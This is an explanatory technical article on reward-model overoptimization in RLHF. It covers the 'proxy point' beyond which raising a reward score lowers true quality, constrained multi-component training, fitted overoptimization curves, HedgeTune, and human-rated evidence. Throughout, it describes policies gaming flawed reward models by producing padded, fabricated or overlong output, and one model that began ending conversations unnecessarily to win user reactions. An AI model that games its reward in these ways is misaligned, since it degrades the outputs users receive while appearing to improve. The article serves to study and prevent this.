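# Finding the Score at Which a Component Reward Model Stops Tracking True Quality

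## What a proxy point is and why each reward model has its own

A proxy point is the average score on a reward model beyond which raising the score further makes a language model's output worse. A reward model is a neural network or an automatic metric that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how highly people would rate the response. Developers train language models to raise this number because asking people to rate every response would cost too much. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "proxy point" and argued that each reward model in a training run has its own.

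### From human choices to a training signal

The standard recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. Then they collect human judgments about which responses are better and fit a reward model to those judgments. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. RLHF is now one stage of post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Post-training also includes imitation of good examples and training on rewards that a program can check.

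The usual way to fit the reward model rests on an assumption that Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write out. The chance that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

A response that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score would not change the fit to the preference data. A score of 2.5 therefore has meaning only on the reward model that produced it, and a threshold of 2.5 set for one reward model can't be assumed to suit another.

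In the reinforcement learning step, researchers call the language model the policy. As its responses change, they stop resembling the ones in the reward model's training data, and the scores become less reliable. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the starting model:

$$\text{reward used in training} = R - \beta \, D_{KL}$$

The KL divergence $D_{KL}$ compares how likely the policy was to write each of its responses with how likely the starting model was to write the same response. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities. It equals zero when the two models behave identically, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the starting model.

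Best-of-n optimizes the same score without any training. The model draws n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. A larger n applies more optimization pressure. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites an upper bound on how far this can move the output distribution from the model's original one. The KL divergence between the two is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for n = 16.

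### Several reward models in place of one

A single score for overall quality hides a lot of detail, so designers often build separate component reward models for qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and safety. They then train on a weighted sum of the components, called the composite reward. Moskovitz and colleagues say this lets developers measure behavior in finer detail and retrain or replace one component without changing the others. The practice has since spread, and *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) describes post-training systems that combine signals about the final answer, the steps toward it, prompt-specific criteria and constraints.

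The split has drawbacks. Someone has to choose the weights, usually through trial runs. Components can conflict, as when a safety model rewards refusing a request that a helpfulness model rewards answering. And once the scores are added together, a rise in the total doesn't show which component caused it.

### The definition

Moskovitz and colleagues define the proxy point as the value of a reward model's score (the proxy reward) beyond which further increases lower ground-truth performance. Ground truth is ideally human judgment, but experimenters often replace it with a gold model, a fixed scorer that never supplies the training reward.

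Wahi's notation makes the definition exact. Let $\hat{J}(\pi)$ be the average proxy reward over prompts and policy $\pi$'s responses to them, and let $J(\pi)$ be the average true quality over the same prompts and responses. Overoptimization occurs between two checkpoints if $\hat{J}$ goes up and $J$ goes down. The proxy point is the value of $\hat{J}$ at the checkpoint where $J$ is highest. Past this point, responses tend to be padded or to contain invented details that give an impression of expertise.

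A reward model can be wrong without having a proxy point. Wahi's example is a scorer that returns true quality plus a constant. Its scores are all wrong, but they rank responses correctly, so selecting harder on them never hurts. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) list four possible shapes for a family of selection methods that includes best-of-n: true reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Only a rise followed by a fall gives a threshold worth aiming for. In an intermediate case, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes in its description of overoptimization, true preference levels off while the score keeps climbing, so there is no sharp peak to locate.

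### Falling quality and lost ranking

People say a reward model has "stopped tracking" quality to describe either of two events. The first is falling quality, when the average true quality of the policy's outputs has peaked and is now declining. The second is lost ranking, when the reward model no longer picks the better of two responses from the current policy more often than chance. These events can happen at quite different times. The checkpoints below are invented.

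| Training step | KL from start | Average helpfulness score | Average true quality (0–10) | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 74% |
| 100 | 3 | 1.8 | 5.9 | 68% |
| 200 | 7 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 62% |
| 300 | 12 | 3.1 | 6.0 | 56% |
| 400 | 18 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 50% |

Quality peaks at step 200, so the proxy point is 2.5. The reward model still ranks 62% of pairs correctly there, and its accuracy doesn't fall to chance until step 400. Training on a scorer that is right more often than wrong can still lower quality, because ranking accuracy counts pairs and ignores how much the two responses in each pair differ in quality. If the scorer is right about many small differences in phrasing but gives very high scores to a few responses full of fabricated facts, those few can have the largest effect on training. Khalaf and colleagues give an exact condition for a softened form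 of best-of-n, in which quality peaks where the covariance between the true reward and the proxy score's percentile reaches zero. Unlike ranking accuracy, covariance weighs each error by its size.

The opposite order also happens in practice. Cieślak and Łubiński studied a model solving grade-school math problems, where success required a correct answer in the required format. One component scorer checked only the format. Over training, the share of fully successful attempts rose from 30% to 65%, while the scorer's AUC against full success, meaning the chance that a random success outscores a random failure, fell from 0.92 to 0.51. The scorer had not deteriorated, since it still separated badly formatted failures from successes almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.995. But by the end, 96% of the failures were correctly formatted wrong answers, which a format checker can't distinguish from successes.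 Even a flawless format checker would have had an AUC of only 0.52. Anyone who took the falling AUC as a sign of overoptimization would have stopped a run that was going well.

One common cause of lost ranking also makes quality fall. Ackermann and colleagues trace both to the reward model's training data. The reward model was trained on the starting model's responses, and the best fit to those is generally not the best fit to what the policy writes later, however much data there was. In their toy task, which used two-dimensional points in place of text, ranking accuracy on the current policy's samples dropped quickly, and true reward rose and then fell. This decay doesn't always happen, though the counterexample comes from a favorable setting, problems with an answer key. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked a reward against an answer key on all 25,600 samples of each training run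 for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. The gap between reward and true accuracy stayed flat, and the average reward never exceeded the accuracy.

A standard accuracy test before training does not locate the proxy point either. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that pairs of proxy and gold models with similar accuracy could overoptimize in visibly different ways. Shang, Strauss and colleagues explain part of the reason in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026). In a simplified setting with one prompt and exact gradients, they prove that a wrong score on a response the policy almost never produces has next to no effect. Underrating a mediocre response can even help, by keeping the policy from settling on it. The effect of a ranking error depends on which responses the policy currently produces and which it is moving toward, so finding the proxy point requires measuring true quality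 during training.

### An average, on one path, in several units

$\hat{J}$ is an average over prompts, so a proxy point of 2.5 is not a cutoff for single responses. The average might be 2.5 because every response scores about that, or because half score 0.5 and half score 4.5. A response that scores 3.5 may be excellent, so filtering out everything above the proxy point would be a mistake. Applying the proxy point to a new set of prompts would also be a mistake, because harder prompts can lower the average even if the policy hasn't changed.

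A proxy point is also specific to one policy and one training path. Shang and colleagues stress that how well a proxy reward works depends on the initial policy and the learning algorithm as well as on the reward's errors. Starting from a different model, or training with a second reward model at the same time, can produce different kinds of responses at the same average score, so the score at which true quality peaks can change. In an experiment on everyday dialogue, Moskovitz and colleagues found that the peak moved when they considered two components together.

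The same peak can be identified by training step, KL or proxy score. In the invented run, it is at step 200, a KL of 7, or a helpfulness score of 2.5; in best-of-n, it would be at a value of n. *Better Call Reward* (2026) includes a real log with the same columns for a model trained on legal questions. At step 15, the KL was about 0.0009, the proxy reward was −0.350, and accuracy on 84 held-out questions was 50%. Accuracy fell to 44% by step 30 and 33% by step 45, when the KL was 0.007 and the proxy reward was −0.088. The best of the three checkpoints is therefore at step 15, a KL of about 0.0009, or a proxy reward of −0.350, though the true peak may be even earlier.

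The log also shows that converting between units can be unreliable. The proxy reward moved by only 0.008 between steps 15 and 30, and those figures come from single training batches, so noise could easily exceed the difference between a good threshold and a bad one. The correlation between proxy and true reward stayed near zero over the whole run, so this proxy may never have had much of a useful range.

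Of these units, only the score can serve directly as a component's threshold. Training steps and KL describe the whole policy, so they are the same for every component, and n describes a selection procedure. The average helpfulness score comes from the helpfulness model alone, and a training program can compare it with a target at every update.

### Why one stopping time cannot serve two components

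With a single reward model, the simple remedy is to collect fresh human ratings during training and stop when they decline. With two, no single stopping point may suit both. For example, helpfulness might have its proxy point at 2.5 and factuality at 0.80, and in a joint run average helpfulness might reach 2.5 at step 200 while factuality doesn't reach 0.80 until step 500. Stopping at step 200 would leave factuality at, say, 0.62, where it could still usefully improve, while waiting until step 500 would overoptimize helpfulness for 300 steps. Stopping anywhere in between would cause some of both problems. A cap on KL is no better, because it also halts everything at once.

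The designer might be able to lower the weight on helpfulness until both components reach their proxy points at the same time, but only by trial and error. Moskovitz and colleagues also point out that the best fixed weighting is best only for a set training duration. Each component therefore needs its own weight that changes during the run.

Constrained training provides that. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the general arrangement: developers maximize some objectives and hold others to constraints. In Moskovitz and colleagues' basic form,

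$$\max_\pi \; v_0(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_i(\pi) \ge \theta_i \;\; \text{for every component } i$$

Here $v_0$ is the average task reward, $v_i$ is the average score on component i, and $\theta_i$ is that component's threshold, set at its proxy point. The proposed task reward is the negative KL divergence, so the goal is to stay as close to the starting model as possible while bringing each component's score up to its threshold.

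A Lagrange multiplier $\mu_i$ enforces each constraint. It is a weight on component i, and after each batch the program changes it according to the shortfall:

$$\mu_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \mu_i + \eta\,(\theta_i - v_i)\big)$$

Suppose the step size $\eta$ is 0.1 and the helpfulness threshold is 2.5. While the average helpfulness score is 1.8, the weight on helpfulness grows by 0.07 per update, which increases the pressure on the policy to raise that score. If the average rises to 2.7, the weight shrinks by 0.02 per update, toward zero, and the KL term pulls the policy back. Factuality keeps its own weight until it reaches 0.80. The formula sets only a minimum, so a helpfulness average of 3.5 is allowed. If responses that raise factuality also raise helpfulness, the helpfulness score can drift past its proxy point even when its weight is zero. Other versions use a maximum or an exact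 target.

Adjusting the weight automatically matters because a fixed weight is easy to set too low or too high. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) used best-of-n to select responses by helpfulness minus a multiple of harmfulness. Average harm exceeded its limit when the multiple was below a certain value, while larger multiples kept harm within the limit but reduced helpfulness more than necessary.

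*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) uses the same mechanism with the inequality reversed to keep a vision-language model's rates of harmful answers and needless refusals each below 10%. Han observes that the scorer must rank responses to the same prompt correctly, because training compares them with each other. Its average score must also be accurate, because the multiplier compares that average with the threshold, and good ranking does not guarantee an accurate average.

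## What mathematics says about where true quality peaks

The easiest way to find a proxy point would be to calculate it from a formula. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave two formulas that make this partly possible. They optimized against reward models of many sizes, scored the results with a gold model in place of people, and looked for simple curves that fit the scores.

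### Two fitted curves and their peaks

Both curves give true quality $R$, counted as the gain over the starting model, as a function of a distance $d$. The distance is the square root of the KL divergence, because KL behaves like a squared distance. The curves are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β are fitted numbers that differ between the two methods and from one reward model to the next. Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how quickly further optimization eats into the gain. In reinforcement learning α barely changed with the size of the reward model while β shrank as it grew, so larger reward models had later peaks.

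At a peak the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which gives

$$d_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, which gives

$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

(One figure caption in the paper labels α/(2β) the maximum gold score. By the paper's own formula that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

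For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.2, quality peaks at d = 2.5, a KL of 6.25, where it is 1.25 above the start. Setting the upper bound on best-of-n's KL, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, equal to 6.25 gives an n of about 1,400 responses. Many papers had treated this bound as exact until *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that it is not. The figure of 1,400 still holds because Gao and colleagues used the same expression to convert n to KL when they fitted the curve, so the error cancels when KL is converted back to n. The error would not cancel in a comparison with the KL of a reinforcement learning run.

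The location of the peak is very sensitive to the coefficients. If β were 0.18 instead of 0.2, the formula would put the peak at an n of about 6,100. But the curve is flat near the top, so drawing 6,100 responses when the right number was 1,400 would lose only about 1% of the gain. In reinforcement learning, the same relative error reduces the gain a little more. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at a KL of 20. Underestimating β by 10% moves the calculated peak to 35, and training to that point would lose about 5% of the gain.

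The best-of-n formula extrapolated well. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results up to n = 1,000, a KL of about 6, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, a KL of about 10. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near the start of training, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues say it probably doesn't hold there, but the finite-slope alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse, or needed an extra parameter. The legal-question run whose best measured checkpoint was at a KL of 0.0009 would fall in this region.

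The formula also gives a rough idea of how much fresh human data helps. Suppose developers split training into k rounds and fit a new reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same and distances add up across rounds, Gao and colleagues show that quality gains an extra term, $\beta d \log k$. Setting the slope to zero again puts the peak at k times its old distance, with k times the gain. As they note, this shouldn't be expected to continue for large k, but it explains why the proxy score at which true quality peaks for one reward model no longer applies after developers retrain it.

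### Noise alone does not make a peak

It is tempting to explain the decline by saying that reward models are noisy. In the simplest model of noise this is wrong. Let a response's score be its true quality X plus independent noise Z, with both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues work out that a response scoring s points above average will, on average, be better than average by

$$s \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

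When true quality and error have equal variances, half of every gain in score is a gain in true quality, so quality keeps rising no matter how strong the selection is.

True quality peaks only if the reward model's errors get worse at high scores. Gao and colleagues attribute such errors mostly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. They tie these errors to β and the noise to the shortfall in α, but they did not test this interpretation separately. If it is right, measuring how noisy a reward model is on ordinary responses is little help in finding its proxy point.

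### Why a KL is not a threshold

The formulas give the KL at which true quality peaks, but a component's threshold has to be a score. Converting the KL into a score requires a second curve that describes how the proxy score grows with distance, and Gao and colleagues failed to find a satisfactory fit for it. For best-of-n, a straight line looked right but predicted badly because the scores bend slightly. Fits to the early part of a run also underestimated the proxy score later on, so a designer who used one would set the threshold below the proxy point. It is safer to optimize until the policy reaches the calculated KL and read the average score there, but this requires much of the run that the formula was supposed to make unnecessary.

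The designer also can't save compute by finding the peak KL with best-of-n and reusing it in training. Both the improvement and the later decline took far more KL in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n. A policy can change in ways that increase KL without affecting the proxy score or true quality, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a lot while adding little KL. When Gao and colleagues plotted true quality against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher quality. The proxy score at the peak therefore carries over better from one method to the other than the KL does, but there is no formula for it.

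### The hacking threshold

Khalaf and colleagues work around the missing curve by replacing raw scores with percentiles. A response's percentile, u, is the share of the starting model's possible responses to the same prompt that have a lower proxy score. For a random response, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the reward model's units. For the highest-scoring of n random responses, u has probability density $n u^{n-1}$ and averages $n/(n+1)$. With n = 4 the chosen response is at the 80th percentile on average, and with n = 99 it is at the 99th.

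Let r(u) be the average true quality of responses at percentile u. The average true quality under best-of-n is then

$$f(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

The function r(u) captures all the reward model's errors that matter for best-of-n. If r rises all the way to u = 1, increasing n always improves true quality, but if r drops near the top, a large n concentrates selection in the range where it has dropped.

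Khalaf and colleagues call the setting at which true reward peaks the hacking threshold. For best-of-n it is a value of n, and setting the slope of f to zero gives the condition for it:

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n \log u)\, u^{n-1}\, du = 0$$

The factor $1 + n\log u$ is negative below a certain percentile and positive above it. This boundary is at about the 78th percentile for n = 4 and about the 99th for n = 100. Raising n a little moves probability from the responses below the boundary to those above it. At the peak, the quality gained above the boundary equals the quality lost below it.

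Their toy example has a true reward proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, scaled to a maximum of 1. This reward rises until about the 92nd percentile, then drops to zero at the top. With n samples, the average true reward is a constant times $n/((n+12)(n+13))$. The average starts at 0.19 for one sample, peaks at 0.68 for n = 12 and n = 13, and falls to 0.32 by n = 80. A user who kept adding samples because the proxy score was still improving would by then have lost more than half of the best attainable average.

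### Solving for the threshold with HedgeTune

In practice nobody knows r(u), so Khalaf and colleagues estimate it from examples. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a batch of responses from the starting model, each with a proxy score and a true-reward score. It sorts the batch by proxy score to get each response's percentile $u_i$. For any candidate n it can then approximate the slope of f with a sum:

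$$\sum_i r(u_i)\left(\frac{1}{n} + \log u_i\right) n\, u_i^{\,n-1}\, \Delta u$$

where Δu is the spacing between percentiles. A standard root-finding method looks for the n at which this sum is zero. Bisection, for example, starts from two values of n where the sum has opposite signs and repeatedly halves the interval between them. The algorithm rounds the result to a whole number.

HedgeTune uses the same batch for every n, so it doesn't have to run best-of-n at each setting. The batch also solves the conversion problem that the fitted curves left open, because weighting its raw proxy scores by $n u^{n-1}$ at the solution gives the average score at that n, which is a proxy point in the reward model's own units. This proxy point is specific to best-of-n, and a reinforcement learning run may reach the same average with different responses.

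Calculating the peak requires true-reward scores, which Khalaf and colleagues list as a main limitation. They suggest a one-time calibration with a language model as judge, or with a stronger reward model too expensive for everyday use. The calculated peak then depends on that scorer's accuracy, particularly at the top of the range. With n = 100, about 63% of the choices come from the top 1% of responses. In a batch of 1,000 labeled responses, that top 1% is ten examples, so misjudging a few of them can move the calculated peak a long way. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* studies soft best-of-n, which chooses among the n responses at random but favors high scores. It bounds how far the method's true reward can fall short of the best possible, but doesn't locate the peak.

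Khalaf and colleagues tried their methods in two settings. In the first, they built a proxy reward model with a known fault. They generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, treated another reward model's scores as the true reward, and made the proxy follow those scores except at the top, where they reversed the relationship so that better summaries scored lower. True reward under best-of-n rose and then fell, and HedgeTune located the turning point. They measured success as the chance that the chosen summary beat a random one by at least 10% in true reward. By this measure, even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of summaries, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen strength did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50.

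The second experiment used errors that arose in training. They trained small proxies, each with 44 million parameters, on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by a gold model. In half of the conditions, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. Each proxy then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Overoptimization appeared in some runs without label noise, but it was more pronounced with noise and with less training data. Where quality rose and then fell, tuning n recovered the peak, and soft best-of-n could hold quality near that level as n grew. In some runs the proxy disagreed with the gold model from the start, so it was best to pick a response at random. They found these operating points through an ordinary search over settings, using the gold scores. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a useful setting exists than that HedgeTune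 can find it from a small labeled sample.

Khalaf and colleagues added tests on MMLU Pro and GPQA, two sets of exam questions with known answers, in their NeurIPS 2025 slides. Hedging also reduced overoptimization in these tests, which used reward models of up to 8 billion parameters. Known answers make true-reward scores easy to obtain, so these are the most favorable conditions for the method.

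### A curve with more than one turn

HedgeTune looks for one root because Khalaf and colleagues believe there is at most one. They state in Theorem 1 that average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has a single interior turning point. The theorem covers best-of-n and similar methods, with any bounded, non-negative true reward. In their slides, they give this result as the idea behind HedgeTune.

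The claim is false, and a short calculation is enough to show it. Under best-of-n the average of $u^k$ is $n/(n+k)$. Let true quality be

$$r(u) = u - u^{10} + u^{100}$$

which stays between 0 and 1, as the theorem requires. Then

$$f(n) = \frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{n}{n+10} + \frac{n}{n+100}$$

| n | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.419 |
| 4 | 0.553 |
| 26 | 0.447 |
| 85 | 0.553 |
| 100 | 0.581 |
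| 1,000 | 0.918 |

Quality peaks near n = 4, falls to its lowest point near n = 26, and rises from there on. The function r(u) describes a plausible reward model. It ranks responses correctly up to about the 77th percentile. The next responses up score well for bad reasons, and quality falls to 0.28 around the 97th percentile. The highest-scoring responses are excellent. The top-scoring response out of four mostly avoids the low-quality range, the top one out of 26 often falls in it, and the top one out of 1,000 is usually above it.

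Khalaf and colleagues misapply Karlin's variation-diminishing theorem in their proof. The theorem limits how often an average can change sign when the function being averaged changes sign only once, but it requires that function to stay fixed as n changes. They apply it to r(u) multiplied by $1/n + \log u$, which depends on n. Its sign change moves from about the 78th percentile at n = 4 to the 96th at n = 26.

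Their rule for telling the four shapes apart also fails. It uses the slope of r at the bottom percentile to predict whether true reward rises or falls at first, and the slope at the top percentile to predict whether it rises or falls in the end. The counterexample rises at both ends, so the rule predicts steady improvement and misses the dip. The rule can be wrong even when r has only one peak. With $r(u) = 0.2 + 0.8u - u^2$, quality peaks at the 40th percentile. The rule predicts that average quality will rise before it falls, but choosing the higher-scoring of two responses already lowers it from 0.267 to 0.233.

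Real data contain hints of late recoveries. With some of the 44-million-parameter proxies, true reward fell or stayed flat at small and medium n and then rose sharply. Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 responses is "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 is about a tornado and scores −0.34, and the best of 30,000 is about a pothole and scores 0.55. These are single draws, and Gao and colleagues caution that individual questions are messier than the average over many. Their averaged curves fit a formula with one peak. A second turn in the average is therefore possible, even if uncommon, and the evidence doesn't show how often it happens.

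### When one peak is guaranteed

A stronger assumption rescues the result. If true quality itself has a single peak in the proxy score, rising up to some percentile c and falling after it, then average quality under best-of-n has at most one peak. To see why, rewrite the slope of f using integration by parts:

$$f'(n) = \int_0^1 r'(u)\,(-\log u)\, u^n\, du$$

The factor $-\log u$ is positive, so percentiles below $c$ contribute positive amounts and those above $c$ contribute negative ones. Dividing the total by $c^n$ preserves its sign and turns $u^n$ into $(u/c)^n$. As $n$ grows, $(u/c)^n$ shrinks for percentiles below $c$ and grows for those above it. The positive part therefore shrinks while the negative part grows in magnitude, so the slope can switch from positive to negative once but can't switch back.

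Here the function inside the average, r′, doesn't depend on n, so Karlin's theorem applies and implies more generally that average quality under best-of-n can't change direction more often than r does. The counterexample reaches this limit, since r and average quality each have one peak and one valley.

Designers can check this by plotting true quality against proxy percentile, using the same labeled batch that HedgeTune needs. If quality rises and then falls once, a search can stop when quality starts to drop, provided the drop is larger than the noise. If quality recovers in the top percentiles, the search has to continue past the drop. The plot is least reliable in those percentiles, where labels are scarcest and a recovery would matter most at large n.

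The guarantee partly extends to reinforcement learning. The ideal policy for the KL-penalized objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by an exponential of its proxy score. As the penalty weakens, average true quality under this policy also has at most one peak if r does. Khalaf and colleagues show that best-of-Poisson, a version of best-of-n that draws a random number of responses, comes within 0.007 of the ideal policy's KL at the same average percentile. Selection is therefore a reasonable approximation of a fully solved training problem. An actual training run may be far from solved because it stops early and adjusts one network that answers every prompt, so its responses during training need not follow the path the ideal policy takes as the penalty weakens.

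### Searching past the first peak

A search that stops at the first decline would choose n = 4 in the counterexample, where quality is 0.553. Showing that this was too early would require continuing through the dip to at least n = 85, where quality recovers to the same level. In a training run, each of those steps costs money and appears at the time to produce a worse model, so most people would stop.

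Root-finding can also return a valley instead of a peak, because the slope is zero at both. If HedgeTune used bisection on the counterexample between n = 10 and n = 1,000, it would find a falling slope at one end and a rising slope at the other, and converge on n = 26, the worst choice in the range. Between n = 1 and n = 1,000, the slope is positive at both ends, so bisection can't be used, since it needs opposite signs. Once the labels exist, it takes little compute to avoid both problems by calculating f(n) itself at widely spaced values, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and refining the search around the n with the highest f(n).

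Averaging over prompts can create a second peak in true reward even when each prompt has only one. Suppose half the prompts have a true reward proportional to $u^2(1-u)$ and the other half have one proportional to $u^{200}(1-u)$, each scaled to a maximum of 1. Best-of-n achieves its highest average true reward at n = 2 or 3 on the first half and at about n = 200 on the second. The average over all prompts reaches 0.36 at n = 3, falls to 0.24 near n = 22 and returns to 0.36 near n = 180. A proxy point is an average over prompts, so a mixture of easy and hard requests could alone produce two candidates for it.

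The same arithmetic applies if the two curves represent true helpfulness and true factuality under a single composite reward, and overall quality is their average. Each component then has one peak, but overall quality has two. Changing the weights in the composite reward changes the ranking of responses and so produces a new r(u), which means a peak calculated for the old weights no longer applies.

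The fitted curves and the percentile argument both assume one ranking and one setting to increase, so neither applies when each component has its own threshold. If average helpfulness and average factuality can vary independently, the best value of each score on its own need not give the best combination, and no theorem here rules out several local peaks in true quality. A local method such as Nelder–Mead, which Moskovitz and colleagues used to look for thresholds during training, can reach one peak and give no indication that a higher one exists.

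## Human ratings of increasingly optimized outputs

HedgeTune and the fitted curves both need true-quality scores, and human ratings are their most direct source. To find where quality peaks, researchers optimize against one reward model to several strengths and collect new ratings at each. Few have done this, mainly because of the cost. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) covered only nine reward models because of the expense. People judged one model trained with each, so the ratings can't show where quality peaks.

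### The summarization experiment

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports the clearest human-rated peak, and one of the earliest. The researchers trained language models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). Paid labelers compared pairs of summaries, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. The researchers then trained a range of policies against one reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, varying the strength of the KL penalty. They measured true quality by each policy's win rate, which is how often labelers preferred its summaries to the ones the posters had written themselves.

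With penalty coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, policies trained against this reward model ended at KLs of 3.8, 9.4 and 19. A policy optimized much further reached 250. Light optimization raised the win rate. Beyond that, the win rate fell increasingly far below what the reward model predicted, and eventually, higher scores went with worse summaries. Stiennon and colleagues plot this turn but don't state the KL or average reward at the peak in their text. For their main results, they used a coefficient of 0.05, which led to KLs of 14 and 18.

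At a KL of 250, the summaries were long, poorly written and full of odd phrasing, though they still gave the rough gist of the post. The reward model's bias toward length probably contributed. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the project's 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

Labelers judged summaries from best-of-n and reinforcement learning to be of similar quality at the same average reward, even though the reinforcement learning policy had moved further in KL. This supports the earlier claim that the proxy score at the peak carries over between methods better than the KL does. The researchers also used best-of-n, with n up to 2,048, to optimize ROUGE, an automatic metric that counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a much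 lower win rate than with the learned reward models, as expected if each scorer has its own proxy point.

Later researchers have mostly replaced the labelers with gold models, as Gao and colleagues did. They can afford to measure many more points on the curve this way, but nobody checks those points against human ratings. The human evidence since 2020 is more limited and differs a lot between helpfulness, factuality and safety.

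### Helpfulness

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) rated a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic assistant at several points during training. Crowdworkers talked to two versions at once and picked the better response at each turn. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, which come from chess and are meaningful only relative to each other. A 174-point lead means a predicted 73% chance of being preferred.

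Helpfulness improved a lot during training, but by less than the reward model predicted. Much of the gap disappeared when Bai and colleagues ran the reward model on the crowdworkers' own conversations. During training, the policy had added a single response to conversations that other models had begun, whereas in the crowdworker tests the competing versions of the policy wrote every reply. A gap between predicted and human-rated quality therefore does not prove overoptimization. For the same reason, a proxy point found in live conversations may not match the average score that a training program computes on its own prompts.

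In a separate test, crowdworkers rated best-of-n outputs for n = 1, 4, 16 and 64, and rated helpfulness rose at every step. The KL at n = 64 is only about 3.2, so helpfulness may peak at a higher KL than the test covered.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a test on a live product. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user would leave a "love" reaction and added it to the training reward at two weights. They randomly assigned users to the old model or one of the new ones, with at least a million prompts for each. Love reactions rose by 9.7% at the moderate weight and 28% at the higher one, but at the higher weight the model also began to end conversations unnecessarily. Users' reactions did not reveal this fault, and they were a poor check on the reward model because it had been trained to predict them.

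Some human evaluations cover only the start and end of training. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a small group of non-experts compared responses from before and after training without knowing which model wrote them. The trained model won 50.7% of the comparisons and lost 8.7%. Training helped, but a checkpoint halfway through might have been better.

For helpfulness, human ratings show quality rising and then falling with further optimization only in summarization, where the reward model scored overall quality. No human ratings show the score at which a separate helpfulness model stops tracking true quality in open conversation.

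### Factuality

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, come closest to a human-rated curve for a factuality component. Their reward came from an entailment model, which estimates whether a source text supports a statement. They used two strengths of optimization to train a model that writes one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, changing both the KL penalty and the randomness of sampling between them. For 100 articles, three people rated each summary by answering four yes-or-no questions, choosing "no" for even a slight fault.

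| | Starting model | Weaker optimization | Stronger optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article, according to the entailment model | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Supported by the article, according to people | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Covers what matters, according to people | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Concise, according to people | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| Average length in words | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

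The fourth question was whether each summary was understandable, and nearly all were. The entailment model's figures and the lengths come from the whole test set.

Roit and colleagues worried that an entailment reward would produce summaries that copied the article or left things out, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. The summaries did become 18% shorter and reused more of the article's words, but people thought they covered the important points better. Quality was still rising at the strongest setting, so the proxy point, if there is one, lies beyond it. At that setting, 95% of summaries passed the entailment model, but people still found unsupported content in more than 40%. Further training could raise the score only a little, and there is no human data on how the policy would change to achieve that.

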